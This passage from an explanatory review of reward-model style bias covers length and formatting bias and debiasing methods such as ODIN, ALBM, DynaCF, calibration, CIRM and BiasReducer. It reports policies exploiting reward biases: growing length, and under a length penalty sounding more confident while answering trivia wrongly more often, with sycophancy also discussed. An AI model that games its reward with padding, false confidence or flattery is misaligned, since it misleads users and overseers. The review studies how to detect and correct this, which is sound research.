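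In the theory, the developer's preferences take priority when the two filters favour different outputs. If the developer and the public share some favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, the model ends up producing whichever of the developer's favourites the public likes best. Applied to style, this suggests that users who dislike bulleted lists couldn't get rid of them by sharing only plain answers, as long as the developer's reward favoured lists in every round. The theory assumes that synthetic text eventually far outweighs the original data and that neither the developer's nor the public's preferences change.

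Tastes change, and it isn't clear whether they move toward a model's habits or away from them. Wei and colleagues assume that people come to like what models show them, and cite evidence that AI assistance changes people's vocabulary and opinions. If people's tastes do shift this way, the loop would strengthen, because human text would also start to contain the trait. But people also get tired of a habit once they recognize it. In Juzek and Ward's first experiment, raters chose the abstract without "delve" in its first sentence about 58% of the time. With β at 10, a preference of that size would cut the word's odds to about one twenty-fifth of their previous value in a single generation.

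## Ways to remove stylistic bias, and what they leave behind

Developers can try to reduce a stylistic bias when they collect comparisons, when they train or correct the reward model, and when they prepare model-written text for further training. Researchers have worked most on length bias, partly because length is easy to measure.

### While people compare answers

The most direct remedy is to show raters pairs that match in style. If both answers about the wine stain have bullets and about 70 words, raters can't choose between them by layout or length. Matching keeps new bias out of the data, but it doesn't remove a bias that the reward model already has. If both answers receive the same bonus for bullets, the bonus cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, so training on these pairs doesn't directly correct it. That may be why Zhang and colleagues' reward model still slightly favoured bold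 text after they had removed every pair that contained it.

A developer can also keep pairs of unequal length but balance them so that the longer answer wins about as often as it loses. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that this can overcorrect. The average answer length was 198 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 261 after training with an ordinary reward model, but fell to 125 with length-balanced data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead generate matched pairs by rewriting answers to differ in content but not in length. This is similar to the repair with counterexamples described earlier.

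Another approach is to collect separate ratings of content and presentation, and train on the content ratings. People seem to agree more about content. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators first chose the text that better answered a prompt, then the one closer to the style of a sample, and they agreed more often on the first question. But that study was about how well models imitate a writer. Raters may also miss errors when they rate content separately. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers barely penalized major errors in short answers even when they rated accuracy on its own. Wu and Aji didn't train reward models on these separate ratings, so their study doesn't show whether doing so would have changed the policy's style.

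Using experts and giving annotators more time may do more to help them catch factual errors than to reduce their preference for longer answers. In Wu and Aji's study, experts penalized factual errors far more heavily than crowd workers did, but the two groups disliked short answers about equally. To isolate the effect of time, a developer could have the same people judge the same pairs of answers under different time limits, then train a reward model on each set of votes.

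Termignon and colleagues are doubtful about fixing the problem at this stage. They see many of these biases, including the outsized influence of an answer's opening words, as ordinary features of human judgment rather than annotation errors. They published the compar:IA votes partly to let other researchers look for corrections afterwards.

### Training the reward model differently

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices, as in ordinary training. An extra term in the loss,

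|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, pushes the quality score toward having no correlation with length and the length score toward having a perfect one. A further term discourages the heads from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

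On human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the quality score did better than policies of similar average length trained on an ordinary reward. Eight college students also preferred the quality-score policies at matched lengths, though they were instructed to value brevity.

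The drop in correlation makes the change look larger than it was. The new reward model agreed with raters 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Since raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, the model must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model by the same calculation.

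A reward model can score longer answers higher this often even when length and score have a correlation near zero, because the correlation covers answers to all prompts, while each pair compares two answers to the same prompt. For example, if easy questions get short answers with high scores and hard questions get long answers with low scores, the model could score the longer answer to every question higher and still show no overall correlation.

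The same researchers tried controlling length during reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length but also reduced the improvement from training. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token helped, but less than the two heads.

All of these methods treat length the same way whatever the question. Bu and colleagues argue that someone who asks for an explanation fit for a five-year-old usually wants detail, whereas someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. Their reward model, ALBM, adds a third head that reads only the prompt and sets how much the length score should count:

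reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

The comparison of methods used the WebGPT data, split into pairs where length seemed to matter ("length-sensitive") and pairs where it didn't ("length-neutral").

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
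| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Suppressing length more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs, where ODIN lowered accuracy by over four points. The trained policies showed the same pattern when GPT-4o compared each with the policy from the ordinary reward model. The ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40% on length-sensitive questions, but won 30% and lost 22% on length-neutral ones. The ALBM policy won more than it lost on both kinds.

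Bu and colleagues divided the pairs into two kinds using the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. This is a weak point because the division then depends partly on the votes that the reward models are supposed to predict. If the length-sensitive pairs are mostly those where the longer answer won, any reward model that gives less weight to length will make more errors on them, whether or not the question called for detail. GPT-4o may also have a length bias of its own. The general point still holds, because a reward model that ignores length can't learn when readers want a longer answer.

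A more selective approach is to keep every pair but give less weight to those where style could explain the preference. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to strip formatting, filler and stock phrases from each chosen answer. During training, they measured how much the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one changed when they substituted the stripped version. The larger the change, the less weight they gave the pair, down to a tenth of normal, and they lowered the weight further if the stripped answer fell behind the rejected one. For example, if the bulleted stain answer led by 0.5 and lost that lead without its bullets and padding, the pair would get half its normal weight.

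Using human comparisons from HelpSteer3, DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is what guessing would score. In these comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%), whereas Wang and colleagues' reweighting lost almost as much on easy comparisons as it gained on hard ones.

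When the weights were computed only once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the result with no reweighting. At that point the reward model hasn't learned which shortcuts to use, so the weights penalize the wrong pairs. DynaCF also leaves the rejected answers unaltered. It was tested only on reward-model benchmarks, so its effect on a trained policy is unknown.

### Correcting a finished reward model

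Retraining a reward model takes data and computing time, so several methods change only its scores. The crudest method subtracts a fixed amount for every character in the response. Because reward models use different scales, a penalty that suits one can be far too weak for another.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the reward scores. They assume that each reward is the sum of an underlying quality score and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus at a given length by averaging the rewards of answers of about that length, or by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length, and then subtract that estimate from the reward.

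For example, suppose the bulleted stain answer gets a reward of 2.0 and the plain one gets 1.5. If the average reward is 1.6 for answers as long as the bulleted one and 1.0 for answers as short as the plain one, subtracting these averages gives corrected rewards of 0.4 and 0.5, so the plain answer now scores higher.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points, and the largest drops were about one point. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Applying the same procedure to Markdown features gained 1.9 points. In one training test, Huang and colleagues used an open reward model, FsfairX, to pick the best and worst of five answers, then ran DPO on the pairs. The policy's answers averaged 1,967 characters before DPO, 2,404 after DPO with the original rewards, and 1,867 after DPO with the calibrated ones. The policy's length-adjusted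 win rate against a baseline was 41.8% with the original rewards and 51.4% with the calibrated ones.

Calibration assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average. When longer answers are better because they contain more, it lowers their rewards too much. Huang and colleagues include a setting that removes only part of the estimated length bonus, but a developer then has to decide how much of the preference for length is legitimate.

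Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene inside the reward model instead. Their method, CIRM, looks for neurons whose activity most closely tracks one of five traits: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. While the model scores an answer, CIRM holds these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values, so they no longer differ between a long answer and a short one. Here are the results for FsfairX on RM-Bench, with the average answer length of a Llama 3 8B policy trained on its choices:

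| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Policy's answers (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 2,368 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 1,881 |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 2,345 |

Calibration turned a reward model that favoured elaborate answers into one that favoured plain ones. Its hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but its average accuracy stayed at 71.3%. CIRM avoided this reversal, but mainly by changing very little. It did somewhat better on another reward model, GRM, where hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. CIRM's policies also did slightly better in most win-rate comparisons, with or without an adjustment for length.

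### BiasReducer and votes against the longer answer

The methods above apply the same correction to every set of answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, prepare several corrections and choose among them for each new dataset. They use the fact that a reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum, r = w·h + b, where h is the list of internal numbers that represents the answer and w is the list of weights. For each of seven traits, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, the method estimates the direction C in which h varies with the trait. It then removes part of what w has in that direction:

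w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Setting λ = 1 removes all of w's component along C. The researchers set λ separately for each trait, choosing the strongest edit that lowers accuracy on ordinary comparisons by no more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the method ranks the traits by how strongly they seem to affect its scores and combines up to four edits. This step uses the answers and their rewards but not the votes.

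To test the method on real preferences, the researchers built Arena-StyleConflict from a public collection of 140,000 Arena votes. They took English comparisons with a single question, no code and a clear winner, where one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. They kept those in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and sampled 1,000 of them. Because no model rewrote the answers, the dataset avoids the accidental edits that are a problem in counterfactual pairs.

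Five reward models agreed with these voters 32.8% of the time on average before editing and 50.8% after. Agreement for the most biased of the five, RM-Mistral-7B, rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons also rose, from 52.5% to 60.8%.

However, both tests contain only cases where the more elaborate answer should lose. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. A reward model that had perfectly learned what most Arena voters prefer might do badly, since the test leaves out every vote that went the other way. Single votes are also noisy, and selecting those that go against the usual pattern probably picks up more careless clicks than usual. The test can show that a reward model follows length and formatting too closely, but a higher score could also mean that the model has started to favour brevity.

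The results from policy training are therefore more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers and scored their quality from 1 to 10.

| Policy and reward | Words per answer | Quality | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
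| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 301 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original reward | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited reward | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

The edit removed most or all of the growth in length without a noticeable loss of judged quality.

### Cleaning text that models have written

A developer can also correct style in the training text. Models wrote most of the data that Meta used to turn Llama 3 into a chatbot, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In early rounds, the team noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks and cleaned the data to reduce such patterns. To correct an overly apologetic tone, it searched for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced the share of examples that contained them.

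Balancing makes sense for a phrase that is sometimes appropriate. Since SFT tends to reproduce a trait at the rate in its training data, deleting every apology would produce a model that seldom apologizes even for a real mistake. A developer who wants to reduce the share of examples that apologize from 20% to 5% can keep about a fifth of the apologetic examples, but choosing the 5% target is harder.

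Phrase filters also miss whatever nobody has listed. OpenAI removed creature words from its data only after users and staff had noticed the goblins. Having a model grade each example can catch faults that no phrase list covers. Meta's team had an earlier Llama 3 model score general English examples for accuracy, instruction-following and tone or presentation, and treated those with top scores as high quality. But with this method, the grader's own preferences in presentation influence what the next model learns.

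Rewriting keeps an example and changes only its style. Boggia nearly eliminated one construction with a few hundred plain answers, which shows that such data can have a strong effect. But the model that does the rewriting may add its own stylistic habits, and the original ones may survive, as they did in most of the paraphrased answers that Sun and colleagues tested. Filtering can also miss a preference when the teacher and student models are closely related, because the preference can pass through text that shows no sign of it.

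Changing tone can also affect content. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tests whether warmth itself is responsible by comparing two models, one trained on the original answers and the other on the same answers rewritten in a direct, firm, professional or warm tone, depending on the subject. If accuracy falls equally in both, the cause is the fine-tuning and not the tone. The paper uses rewriting because instructions in the prompt had failed to control tone reliably.

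### A shorter model that was more often wrong

A remedy can remove the bias it targets and still make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least style-biased on RM-Bench. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. The optimization pressure β was 50, which the paper writes as its inverse, 0.02.

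| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also got many more trivia questions wrong. Its confidence rose and became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes.

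Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift in optimization pressure. When a length penalty keeps the policy from gaining reward by writing more, it can still gain reward by sounding certain, because reward models tend to score confident wording higher. The penalty also discourages cautious phrases because they add length.

The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but not that it did so through the reward's preference for confident wording. A policy penalized for length might also skip reasoning it needed to reach the right answer, which could explain the lost accuracy without any preference for confidence. At the strongest setting, writing 34 fewer tokens was worth 2.7 points of reward, which may be a lot on this model's scale. Repeating the run with a reward that didn't favor confident wording would distinguish the two explanations.

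Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, though it could in others. The researchers also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the question. For answers like these, a length penalty would favour siding with the user.

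### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the shift

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench score a reward model on answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

The proof uses an example with three measurements of each answer: length, confidence and quality. The reward is simply their sum, and the correction removes length from it. The starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, with each measurement in units of its standard deviation. Under the formula for the ideal policy, training on a reward moves the average of each measurement by β times its covariance with that reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the results by

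change in average confidence = −β × Cov(length, confidence)

change in average quality = −β × Cov(length, quality)

Both covariances depend on the starting model's answers. If a model's longer answers tend to be worse (a covariance between length and quality of −0.5) but are no more or less confident, the correction raises quality by 0.5β and doesn't change confidence. If another model's longer answers hedge more (a covariance between length and confidence of −0.5) and tend to be slightly better (a covariance between length and quality of +0.1), the same correction raises confidence by 0.5β and lowers quality by 0.1β. The benchmark score must be the same in both cases, because the reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same.

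An exception is a benchmark whose answers come from the starting model. An analyst who knows β can weight each of these answers by exp(β·r) to estimate what the ideal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested post-hoc calibration on five reward models. When all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration. Three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured longer answers before. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after calibration, and one selected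 correct answers 3.6 points less often.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published papers on removing such biases. Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting, either in their own papers or in the retests. Twelve other papers measured a trained or selected policy and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about its other traits to rule out a shift, which the researchers define as any change in another unwanted trait, even a decrease. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. So none of the 30 had enough evidence to show that a bias was gone and had not been replaced. This is a strict standard, and many of the methods may well work.

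To see how a correction changes a policy's answers, a developer trains one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, or runs best-of-N with each, and compares the answers' quality and other traits. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more unrelated starting models, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They also recommend reporting the overall size of the rewards before and after the correction, because shrinking all the rewards weakens training, which by itself can make a trait rarer.

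Such tests cover only the traits someone chose to measure, and comparing averages can hide a policy that has become much wordier on some questions and much terser on others. They also require a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's biases, which is easier to find for trivia than for advice. BiasReducer's training results partly meet this standard because they cover two starting models and score length and sycophancy separately. But its main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the measures that got worse under the length penalty.
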